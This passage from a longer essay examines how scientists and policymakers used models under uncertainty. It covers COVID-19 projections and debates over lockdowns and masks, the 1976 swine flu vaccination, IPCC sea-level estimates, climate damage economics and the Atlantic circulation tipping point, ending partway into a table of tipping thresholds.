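d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here β is the number of people a case would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which cases stop being infectious. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a case infects 0.4 people a day for six days, R0 is 2.4.

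With that R0, the number of infectious people starts to fall once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of the population has caught the disease. But a great many people are infectious at that moment, and they go on infecting others. To find where the epidemic ends, a modeller can divide the first equation by the third, which removes time. The susceptible share then shrinks exponentially as infections accumulate. If *z* is the share of people who have caught the disease by the end,

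1 − *z* = exp(−R0 *z*)

For R0 = 2.4, the solution is about *z* = 0.88, where both sides equal 0.12. So about 88% of people catch the disease, however fast it spreads, if they mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour.

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a much more detailed calculation in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Report 9). Their model simulated individuals with homes, schools and workplaces. With the same R0 of 2.4 and no countermeasures, 81% of the population caught the virus. This is below the SIR model's 88% largely because real contacts overlap. Someone who sees the same family and colleagues every day can infect each of them only once, whereas in the SIR model every contact is with a random member of the population. In Great Britain, 81% is about 53 million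 people, of whom roughly 1% died in the simulation. That gave about 510,000 deaths, not counting any extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals might cause.

The simple equation gives a similar number of infections to the simulation, but it can't be used to compare policies. In Report 9, isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s apart from others for a few months cut peak demand for hospital beds by two thirds and halved deaths, to about 250,000. Closing schools and universities as well lowered the peak further but cut deaths by only about 30% instead of half, which few people would have guessed from a verbal argument. This happened because the measures were temporary, and people who escaped infection in the spring were infected after the over-70s had gone back to normal life.

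Ferguson's team called the scenario without countermeasures unlikely because people would react even if governments didn't. People did react, so nobody can directly check the projection of 510,000 deaths. After lockdowns and a vaccination programme, the United Kingdom had recorded nearly 227,000 COVID-linked deaths by May 2023, according to Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*.

### Two early positions

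*Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, a note dated 26 January 2020, seven weeks before Report 9, called for drastic action without fitting any model to the outbreak. In it, the complexity researchers Norman and Bar-Yam, with Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, urged governments to restrict travel while they still knew little about the virus. They argued that modern transport would make it spread faster than past epidemics, that people without symptoms might pass it on undetected by temperature checks, and that early estimates of R0 were probably too low.

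Lastly, a small sample can miss superspreaders and so underestimate R0. If 95 cases in 100 infect one person each and the other five infect 30 each, R0 is 2.45. A team that traces only ten cases has a 60% chance of including no superspreader, in which case it would conclude that R0 is 1 and the epidemic is barely sustaining itself.

These were good reasons to restrict travel early, but Norman and colleagues also argued in the note that governments must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis here, because a society that keeps taking a small risk of extinction will eventually die out. If each outbreak had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving a thousand outbreaks would be 37%. But they described a causal mechanism without estimating the probability of extinction or the cost of the precaution, and they gave no rule for telling which new pathogens justify closing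 borders. A mechanism alone can be enough to justify restricting travel for a few weeks, but hardly for a year.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for exposing unreliable medical research, took the other side on 17 March. In *A fiasco in the making?* (2020), he warned that governments were adopting drastic measures without knowing how many people had caught the virus. The best data came from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, where seven of about 700 infected people had died. After adjusting for the passengers' age and allowing for other uncertainties, he put the death rate among infected Americans between 0.05% and 1%. If the true rate was near the low end, he wrote, locking down the world might be like an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat.

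He then took a death rate of 0.3%, supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus, and got about 10,000 deaths. The 1% is the weak point, because the final-size equation gives an epidemic that small only if R0 is about 1.005. With 81% infected, as in Report 9, the same death rate gives 800,000 deaths, and even the lowest death rate in his range gives more than 130,000. Ioannidis was right that nobody knew the death rate, but the general model already showed that an uncontrolled epidemic would not stop at 1%. The United States had recorded more than a million deaths by mid-2022.

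Ioannidis and two co-authors later objected that the 10,000 was one of two extreme scenarios, not a prediction. The other was tens of millions of deaths worldwide. The essay partly supports them. In it, Ioannidis gives both scenarios and says the data were not enough to choose between them, but he also says he does not espouse the pessimistic one. He was right to ask for repeated tests on random samples of the population, which cost very little compared with a lockdown. Britain began such a survey within weeks.

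### Forecasts that failed

The two camps debated in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed predictions that had gone badly wrong. One hospital's model had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. In March, modellers had expected New York State to need about 140,000 hospital beds, far more than it used. Forecasts before COVID had also been poor. Modellers had predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths from the 2009 swine flu, but there were 457.

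Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, agreed that the forecasts were useless, but thought it was a mistake to expect anything better. Exponential growth magnifies small errors. Suppose infections are equally likely to double every three days or every five. After 30 days, a single case becomes 1,024 at the faster rate or 64 at the slower one, for an average of 544. Averaging the two growth rates first gives only 256. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected damage, so poor data are a reason for more caution.

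Taleb and colleagues also relied on an analysis of the death tolls of past pandemics. In a fat-tailed (Pareto) distribution, the chance that an outbreak kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). When α is 1, an outbreak ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average. When α is lower, as they found for pandemics, the largest outbreaks dominate and the average has no limit except the size of the world's population. The average of past outbreaks is then almost useless for predicting the next one. They concluded that, for contagious threats to survival, we should act without waiting for evidence of harm and relax only once we have "evidence of no harm".

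Ioannidis and colleagues found a serious flaw in the data behind Taleb's argument about extreme epidemics. The analysis covered the 72 best-known epidemics in history, and historians remember the deadliest. Thousands of outbreaks that killed a few thousand people each have probably left no record. Adding them would make a typical outbreak look much milder, but the Black Death would still be on the list, so Taleb's point about the extremes holds.

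They also objected to Taleb's comparison of precautions with seat belts and fire insurance, because seat belts cost next to nothing, whereas a long lockdown is more like a ban on commuting, or insurance that costs more than the house. If governments plan for the worst the virus might do, they should also plan for the worst a lockdown might do. Taleb's rule gave him no good answer to this, because no one can provide evidence that a lockdown does no harm either.

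Taleb and colleagues pointed out that a forecast can prevent what it predicts by frightening people into staying at home. This excuses some of the failed forecasts, perhaps including the one for Georgia. It doesn't explain why some models could not predict the next day's deaths, when people had no time to react. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, treat models like Report 9 as ways to explore possible futures, which need a different test from a prediction of next week's hospital admissions. A good explanation of how an epidemic spreads can still give poor predictions of its exact path.

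By June the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Ioannidis and colleagues wrote that immediate "better-safe-than-sorry" responses are legitimate until scientists know a new virus's basic features, and that a short lockdown made sense when 50 million deaths were possible. They wanted governments to reconsider as data came in. *WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19* similarly concludes that early precaution may have been justified but should have adapted better as information improved. Ioannidis and colleagues also wrote that hospitals had waited for "tsunamis that never came", but by January 2021 English hospitals held almost twice as many COVID patients as in the first wave.

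### Models against trials

In May 2020 the philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller argued in Boston Review that these quarrels reflected two traditions in epidemiology. In his account, public health epidemiologists accept many kinds of evidence and rely on theory and models. Clinical epidemiologists, including Ioannidis, come from a tradition of testing drugs and distrust anything short of a good randomised trial. Fuller wanted scientists to borrow from both, and Dinerstein, in *Coronavirus*, quotes his advice to keep "acting with one hand while collecting more information with the other".

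Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, replied that the real disagreement was over when to act. He saw no merit in a compromise between people who consider all the evidence and people who rule some of it out. Requiring trials makes sense for heart drugs, but Hellewell (2020) notes in *When are models “just a model”?* that they are expensive and slow, and nobody could have run one on lockdowns in March 2020.

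Lipsitch cited two clinical epidemiologists who in 2001 advised "cautious inaction" on mobile phones and brain cancer, but thought that no precaution against a contagious disease could be excessive. Lipsitch rightly found the second claim exaggerated, but the contrast is useful. If phones do cause a few cancers, the annual harm stays much the same during a five-year study, whereas an epidemic that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month.

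Ioannidis answered that policymakers must count the harms of restrictions as well as their benefits. *The case against lockdown* (Carrigan, 2021) reproduces a passage in which he cited modelling that suggested 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025 and a doubling of malaria deaths in 2020. He said he hoped these predictions would prove as wrong as some of the COVID ones. The malaria prediction did prove wrong, since deaths rose by about a tenth. He was right to raise the harms, but no trial had established them, so he had to rely on models, the kind of evidence he distrusted in the case for lockdown.

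### Masks and the air

The dispute over masks was a more direct test of the demand for trials, because a trial was at least possible. In early April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) said there was no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community. It changed its advice on 5 June, as *The challenges of responding to misinformation during a pandemic* recounts. In March it had also announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. The official view was that the virus travelled mainly in large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so distance and clean hands mattered most.

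Health bodies wanted direct proof before they accepted that the virus also floats in smaller particles, or aerosols. Such proof was hard to supply because live virus is difficult to collect from the air. The usual evidence for droplets was that people mostly infect those close to them, but this fits aerosols too, because an aerosol is densest near the person breathing it out. Better evidence came from events such as a choir practice in Washington state in March 2020, where one singer apparently infected 52 of the 60 others.

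A formal model of airborne infection already existed. Engineers had used the Wells-Riley equation since the 1970s:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*Iqpt* / *Q*)

*P* is a person's chance of infection in a shared room, *I* the number of infectious people there, *q* the infectious doses each breathes out per hour, *p* the air a person inhales per hour, *t* the time and *Q* the flow of fresh air. With one infectious person, 100 doses an hour, half a cubic metre inhaled per hour, two hours and 200 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, the chance is 39%. Doubling the ventilation cuts it to 22%. The equation could not prove that COVID-19 was airborne, but it showed how much avoidable risk people would face if officials wrongly assumed it was not. Officials who assumed that droplets spread the virus told people to wipe surfaces and had little reason to tell them to open windows.

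That spring, Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who wrote a popular textbook on evidence-based medicine, argued for recommending masks before trial results were available. Masks were cheap, they plausibly blocked some virus, and waiting could lead to many deaths. Even a small effect might matter a lot. If other measures have brought the reproduction number down to 1.3, 42% of people would eventually catch the virus. Masks that cut transmission by 15% would lower the number to about 1.1 and the share infected to 18%. Starting from 2.4, the same cut would lower the share infected only from 88% to 81%.

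Even Ioannidis and colleagues agreed with her about masks. They put "mask use in appropriate settings" in the same class as seat belts, although the earlier influenza trials they cited had found a 47% reduction in the odds of infection that was not statistically significant. They accepted weaker evidence for a cheap measure than for a lockdown, as the formula *p* > *C*/*L* implies they should.

The later trials did not give a clear answer. In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues (2020) gave surgical masks to about half of some 6,000 people. Infections occurred in 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial took place when few other Danes wore masks, and it measured only whether masks protect the wearer, not whether they protect other people. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) promoted masks in about 300 Bangladeshi villages and compared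 them with 300 others. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The fall was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones.

In 2023 a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, pooled these trials with older ones and found that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference. Many readers concluded that masks don't work, but Cochrane's editor-in-chief called that reading inaccurate, because most of the trials had tested whether *promoting* masks slows infection, and many participants hadn't worn them consistently. The New Atlantis' *The Masking Debate We Didn't Have* criticizes both camps for treating mask policy as a purely scientific question. The trials count against confident claims that mandates would stop the epidemic, but they don't show that Greenhalgh was wrong to act first, since her case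 rested on a small burden and a possible benefit. That case would be weaker for more burdensome measures, such as masking small children at school for years.

The dispute over terms lasted until April 2024, when the WHO stopped distinguishing sharply between droplets and aerosols. It now refers to "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes and to transmission "through the air". Some researchers still want trials first. According to Naked Capitalism's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024), their critics accuse them of making unreasonable demands that others can use for political ends.

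### What a week's delay cost

Britain's government did have a model. On 3 March, almost two weeks before Report 9 came out, its scientific advisers considered Imperial College's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020). But the advisers underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. In mid-March they thought cases were doubling every five or six days, while later estimates were nearer three. An epidemic grows about 2.4-fold in a week at the slower rate and fivefold at the faster one.

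The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic reported on these decisions in November 2025. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports that its chair, Baroness Hallett, called the response "too little, too late". The inquiry called February 2020 a "lost month". Ministers introduced voluntary measures on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports the inquiry's finding that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, roughly half the total. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry also found a lockdown might have been unnecessary if the voluntary measures had come sooner. The delay therefore led to more deaths and may also have led to the lockdown that sceptics most wanted to avoid.

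The estimate of 23,000 comes from a model, so it depends on how people would have behaved if the lockdown had come earlier. If they were already staying at home out of fear, the lockdown did less, and bringing it forward would have saved fewer lives. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, the compulsory measures deserve less credit, but there is still a case for acting sooner in some form. Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England* reached the same general conclusion about acting sooner.

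Critics also attacked Report 9, which had been central to much of the March debate. Some complained that its code was untidy. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon say in *CovidSim Report 9* that an independent check then reproduced the results, which rules out one kind of error but can't show that the assumptions were right. *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad* (2022) makes the deeper criticism that Report 9 failed because it relied on one master model, and argues that modellers do better when they build on the details of a particular outbreak. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and colleagues argued that the data and models were too poor to justify lockdowns at all. Other philosophers replied that Report 9 had not been too pessimistic about deaths or intensive care.

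### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests suggested that more than 200 others there had caught the same virus. It resembled the one doctors then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials had an analogy with 1918 and a theory that pandemics occur about every ten years, but no estimate of how well the virus spread.

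Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. The government stopped in December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Investigators eventually counted 532 cases among the recently vaccinated, 32 of them fatal, and estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. In 2007 epidemiologists used records from the base to estimate that the virus's R0 was only about 1.2 even in crowded barracks.

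The outcome alone doesn't prove that Ford was wrong in March. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed about 100,000 Americans. If vaccination could have halved a similar toll, it was worth risking 32 deaths, counting lives alone, as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.06%. The stronger criticism concerns what officials did between March and October. In a study commissioned by the next administration, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that officials had combined two decisions, making the vaccine and injecting it, and had never settled what evidence would make them reconsider. That summer Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had suggested that the government store the vaccine and wait for signs of an outbreak. Manufacturing had to start early because it takes months, but by October nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else, and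 the doses could have stayed in storage.

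## Climate tipping points: thresholds that the models left out

Cowen named climate change alongside COVID as a danger with models that people can inspect and test. Scientists have been building climate models since the 1960s, and have predicted the overall rise in temperature fairly well. They have had much more trouble modelling tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system such as an ice sheet or an ocean current shifts to another state and does not easily return. The scientists assessing this danger often wanted an adequate model themselves before they would give a number.

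### Sea level without the fast ice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), which summarises climate science for the world's governments, projected that by the 2090s sea level would be 0.18 to 0.59 metres higher than in the 1980s and 1990s. The range covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers, and the balance between snowfall and surface melting on the ice sheets. In these calculations, that balance in Antarctica lowered sea level by 0.02 to 0.14 metres, because warmer air brings more snow.

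The range left out most of what would happen if the ice began to flow faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If warm water thins a shelf, the glaciers behind it speed up. As they thin, their edges lift off the rock and retreat inland, which reduces friction and makes the ice flow faster still. By 2007 scientists had observed parts of this process. Glaciers accelerated after the Larsen B ice shelf collapsed, and elsewhere in Antarctica thinning at the coast had sped up ice as much as 150 kilometres inland within a few years. The models could not reproduce such rapid changes, and the IPCC listed the missing processes among its key uncertainties.

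In its rough estimates, the panel assumed that the recent loss from faster flow would continue at the same rate, which added about 3.5 centimetres to the range. If the loss grew in proportion to warming, the upper end would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres. But the panel wrote, "No models are available for such a link", so it left this further rise out of the total and declined to judge how likely it was.

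The IPCC also tried to find an upper limit, as the Los Alamos physicists had done in 1946. It calculated that if all the exposed fast-flowing ice in Antarctica, some 270,000 square kilometres, thinned by 2 metres a year, the sea would rise by about 1.5 millimetres a year, or 15 centimetres in a century. The IPCC chose 2 metres because it was among the faster rates that anyone had measured. This limit was much weaker than the physicists', because ice can thin by more than 2 metres a year.

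### Why the authors gave no number

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with scientists and the panel's documents to explain the omission. In 2001 the panel had called a major loss of West Antarctic ice this century "very unlikely" and had given an upper limit for later centuries. New observations then undermined the models behind those judgements. O'Reilly and her co-authors consider this the main cause, but they also blame the panel's new writing teams, its new chapter structure and the greater public scrutiny it faced. Authors elsewhere in the same assessment also disagreed about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but they published the full spread of estimates.

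In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, Curry (2012), a climate scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, found no misconduct in this history. She thought the panel had been overconfident in 2001 and had then failed to explain why it changed its mind. She would have published every plausible scenario, including back-of-the-envelope ones, with a rough judgement of how likely each was. O'Reilly and her colleagues, who are much more worried about warming than Curry, also suggested publishing the range of possible numbers.

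The scientists had other choices, according to *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues. They could have used the flawed models with a warning, published several simple estimates side by side, or called the same numbers a probable lower bound, which would have required no new model. Brysse and colleagues think the decision reflects a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama", in which scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists have reason to be wary of raising an alarm. In 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf.

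Brysse and colleagues cite several comparisons of old projections with later measurements as evidence of the habit. For example, sea level rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the panel's 2001 report had predicted less than 2. These comparisons fit their explanation but don't prove it, because there are only a handful of them and the panel's first report had predicted too much warming.

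More recent measurements also suggest that the 2007 projections were cautious. By 2023 the sea was rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year. The panel's central estimate for the 2090s, under medium emissions, was 3.8 millimetres a year, although its range extended to 6.0.

### How later reports handled the ice

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, examined how later reports used the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections. The IPCC had published a table with a range that it judged to have about a two-thirds chance of being right. A note in the text added that a collapse of Antarctic ice could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more. Of five regional assessments that used these figures without help from an IPCC author, four treated the range as 90% certain, and only one cited the note as a reason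 to consider a higher figure.

In 2021 the IPCC included the disagreement between models in its projections of sea-level rise. If one model gave a likely rise of 0.6 to 0.9 metres and another gave 0.7 to 1.6, it would report a range of 0.6 to 1.6, because an average would hide the difference. For the less certain processes it used a survey of experts and a single model of collapsing ice cliffs, and labelled the results "low confidence". RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* reports that the IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 with very high emissions.

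That worst case may be a false alarm. In the cliff model, a retreating glacier exposes cliffs too tall to support their own weight, and they keep collapsing. DeConto (2021) used such a model to argue that missing the Paris climate targets could set off "rapid and unstoppable" sea-level rise. But SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) reports a Dartmouth College study that found Thwaites Glacier, in West Antarctica, highly unlikely to collapse rapidly this century.

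Some governments still planned for the ice loss that the models left out. In 2009 a British assessment added a high-end scenario of up to 1.9 metres of sea-level rise to the panel's figures, for contingency planning and monitoring. Engineers could plan defences in stages and bring the later stages forward if the sea rose faster than expected, rather than build for 1.9 metres at once. Using an extreme scenario this way costs little, so planners can accept weak evidence for it.

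### A damage curve with no threshold

Nordhaus's DICE model estimates the economic loss from warming with a quadratic curve that has no threshold. It puts the loss at 2.1% of output at 3°C. Warming from 2.9°C to 3.0°C costs 0.139% of output, and the next tenth of a degree costs 0.144%. The estimated loss rises smoothly with temperature, even if an ice sheet starts to collapse at a particular temperature.

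This curve adds up separate estimates for parts of the economy and regions of the world, as the Cato Institute points out. It was not estimated from past changes in global temperature and output. Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat surveyed 27 studies, collected 36 estimates, and added 25% for damage the studies had omitted. They put the loss at 2.04% of income at 3°C, with a margin of error of 2.21 points, larger than the estimate itself. They also looked for a threshold and found no sign of one, but few economic studies had modelled a tipping point, so a survey of their results was unlikely to reveal one. Nordhaus had made a similar complaint about *The Limits to Growth*, saying that its results only reflected the assumptions put into it.

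Other choices lead to very different results. According to *Few and not so far between*, counting the same estimates more than once and leaving out relevant variables had made the curve too flat. Its preferred curve raised the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to three or four times DICE's figure, or four or five times with catastrophic effects included.

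A smooth damage curve can still account for thresholds when their location is uncertain. Suppose that crossing a tipping point reduces output by 10%, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2°C and 6°C. The expected loss then rises steadily, from 2.5% at 3°C to 5% at 4°C. DICE's mistake is therefore the size of its damage estimates. At 3°C, this one invented tipping point adds more to the expected loss than all the damage in DICE. The size of the estimates affects policy. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) point out in *Climate tipping points* that economists who assumed tipping was very unlikely had found 3°C of warming to be optimal.

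### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that no model fitted to ordinary damage could settle how much to spend on preventing extreme damage. Economists assume that an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. On one common assumption, its value quadruples each time income halves. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that climate change halves people's income *n* times. The value today of providing one extra pound in those ruined futures is then the sum of

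*p*ₙ × 4ⁿ

over every *n*. If each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before, the terms shrink quickly and the sum is small. But nobody has observed the extremes, so an economist has to infer from limited data how widely the outcomes might spread. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which the chances eventually fall too slowly to offset the rising value of a pound.

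For example, let *p*ₙ be 1% divided by *n*⁴. The first four terms are small (0.040, 0.010, 0.008 and 0.010), but the tenth is about 1, the twentieth is about 69,000, and the sum grows without limit. This result is called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost everything to protect itself against outcomes so unlikely that no data could rule them out.

Nordhaus replied that the infinity came from special assumptions, above all that the value of a pound rises without limit as income approaches zero. Anyone who believed that would pay any price to reduce a tiny risk from asteroids, which nobody does. He also tried extreme values in DICE and found that a catastrophe required a combination of a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and governments that failed to respond.

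Nordhaus is right about the infinity. Twenty halvings would leave people with a millionth of their present income, and they would have died long before that. Weitzman accepted that some limit was needed, but warned that the answer would depend on where it was set. In the example, stopping after five halvings gives a total of 0.08, and stopping after ten gives 1.8. World income per head is around $14,000, so five halvings would leave each person roughly $440 a year, close to the least anyone can live on. The lower total is therefore more sensible, but it still depends on probabilities that the economist had to assume.

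Robert Pindyck, who had reviewed the work on irreversible decisions, criticized the models as a whole in 2013. He wrote that modellers could choose almost any damage curve because neither theory nor data supported a particular one. He called the models "close to useless" for policy and said they created a false impression of knowledge and precision. He suggested asking experts for rough estimates of how likely a catastrophic outcome is and how much it would cost, then doing a simple calculation in the open, instead of having governments wait for a better model. This would show which inputs are guesses, though it would not make them more accurate.

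### Putting a price on tipping points

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, tried to repair the models. They found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points, but only 21 had any basis in the physics. Many of the rest represented a tipping point as an arbitrary cut in output. They rebuilt the usable models of eight tipping points inside one larger model and ran it 10,000 times. The expected social cost of carbon rose by about 25%, from $52 to $65 a tonne.

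| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane escaping from the sea floor | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Arctic sea ice and snow | −1.7% |

The smallest numbers are small partly because nobody had modelled some of the effects. For the loss of the Amazon rainforest, this table counts only the carbon released, which equals about five years of the world's emissions from fossil fuels and industry. A weaker Atlantic circulation appears as a benefit because it cools some countries that would otherwise get too hot, and the model leaves out its effects on rainfall and marine life. The ice-sheet models also predicted less sea-level rise than the IPCC's 2013 report. Dietz and colleagues list these gaps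 and say 25% is probably an underestimate.

The average also hides the extremes, because the social cost of carbon more than doubled in about one run in ten. When Dietz and colleagues assumed stronger aversion to risk, the average increase rose to 58%, while the median increase was only 22%. A few extremely bad runs produced most of the gap between the average and the median, which is a mild case of what Weitzman described.

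They also estimated that tipping points would reduce global consumption by about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues, in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, called the 6°C figure inconceivable. They wrote that the Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago, and that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation could be catastrophic for food production. They objected to representing tipping points with a quadratic curve, and instead proposed a curve in which damage becomes catastrophic at about 3.5°C.

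In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) pointed out that 1.4% is only the extra loss from tipping points, on top of the much larger loss from warming itself. They also showed that the critics' alternative wrongly treats all American spending on the environment in the 1990s as a cost of climate change. Both points are correct, but neither makes 1.4% believable, because the model can't count a failed harvest that none of the original studies included. The figure is useful as a minimum, and a reader who takes it as a best estimate will repeat the mistake that many made with the 2007 sea-level range.

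### Two boxes of sea water

The Atlantic circulation was one of the first parts of the climate shown in equations to have a threshold. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, sinks in the seas around Greenland and returns south at depth. In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel modelled this circulation as two connected boxes of water, one tropical and one polar.

Cold makes the polar water dense, which drives the flow. Rain, rivers and melting ice dilute the polar water and make it lighter, which slows the flow. The flow also carries salt north, so if it weakens, less salt arrives, the polar water becomes lighter still, and the flow weakens further.

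Let *y* be the share of the temperature effect that the difference in salt cancels. In scaled units the strength of the flow is 1 − *y*. For the circulation to hold steady, it must carry fresh water away as fast as it arrives. If *E* is the rate of arrival,

*E* = *y*(1 − *y*)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *y* = 1/2. If *E* is larger than 1/4, the present circulation can't balance the fresh water at any strength, and it collapses.

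The decline before the threshold can look mild. At *E* = 0.16, the flow is 80% of what it would be with no fresh water. At 0.24 it is 60%, and at 0.25 it is still 50%. Just beyond that, the flow drops through zero and settles into a weak circulation in the opposite direction. Reducing *E* back to 0.24 doesn't restore the old flow, because the reversed circulation can persist until *E* falls to zero.

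Stommel's model therefore proves that a threshold can follow from simple and plausible assumptions, much as the Big Push model did for the poverty trap. But it can't give a date for the collapse. Suppose *E* rises by 0.001 a year. If it is 0.16 today, the collapse is 90 years away, and if it is 0.22, 30 years away. The flow would be at 80% of its maximum in the first case and 67% in the second, but nobody has measured the maximum. The model also leaves out the winds, the shape of the sea floor and every other ocean.

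### The dispute over a date

The same equation suggests a way to look for a warning. After a small disturbance, the flow in the model recovers at a rate of

*r* = √(1 − 4*E*)

The value of *r* is 0.6 when *E* is 0.16 and 0.2 when *E* is 0.24, and it reaches zero at the threshold. A circulation close to collapse should therefore fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly. If *E* rises steadily, *r*² falls in a straight line, and a researcher can extend that line to find when *r*² will reach zero.

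Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, of the University of Copenhagen, used a more general version of this method in 2023. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens substituted sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 onward. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

Small errors in the recovery rate can greatly change the predicted date. Suppose the rate was 0.6 fifty years ago and is 0.5 now. Extending the line puts the collapse 114 years away. If today's rate is really 0.55, the collapse is 263 years away, and if it is 0.45, only 64. Errors of this size are plausible because old temperature records come from ships that used different instruments on different routes. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other records and other indirect measures of the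 circulation, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The Ditlevsens' range had left out uncertainty about the choice of method, which turned out to be much larger than the uncertainty it included.

In 2024, René van Westen and colleagues slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model. After more than 1,700 simulated years, the circulation collapsed within about a century, and parts of Europe cooled by 5 to 15°C. This answered the suspicion that the threshold existed only in very simple models. But the collapse required about half a million cubic metres of fresh water a second, some sixty times what the Greenland ice sheet now loses. They attributed this partly to errors that make the simulated circulation too stable. They also identified a warning sign in the movement of salt at the southern end of the Atlantic, and said that observations show the real ocean heading towards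 the threshold, but they gave no date.

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether the circulation can shut down. Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme warming or large inputs of fresh water in 34 climate models. The circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds around Antarctica, which Stommel's boxes leave out, keep pulling deep water to the surface, and water has to sink somewhere to replace it. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at simulations that continued beyond 2100 and found that the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions.

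These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. Drijfhout's team counted a weak, shallow flow as a shutdown, but Baker's team would not count it as a complete collapse. The percentages are shares of a small set of models, all of which may be too stable, so they are not the probability of a shutdown in the real ocean.

Some people have acted on the risk that the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse without knowing when it might happen. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists warned the Nordic governments that the risk had been greatly underestimated, and in 2025 Iceland began to treat a possible collapse as a threat to its national security. Planning for food and energy supplies is a small burden for Iceland compared with losing much of its warmth, and it can do this planning whether the collapse would come in 2057 or 2157.

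### Where the thresholds may lie

The most widely used list of tipping points comes from a team led by Armstrong McKay (2022), which reviewed more than 200 papers. The threshold estimates combine models, observations and evidence from the distant past with the team's own judgement. Some of the main thresholds are below, in degrees of warming since preindustrial times.

| System | Best estimate | Range | Time the change would take |
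|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | 10,000 years |
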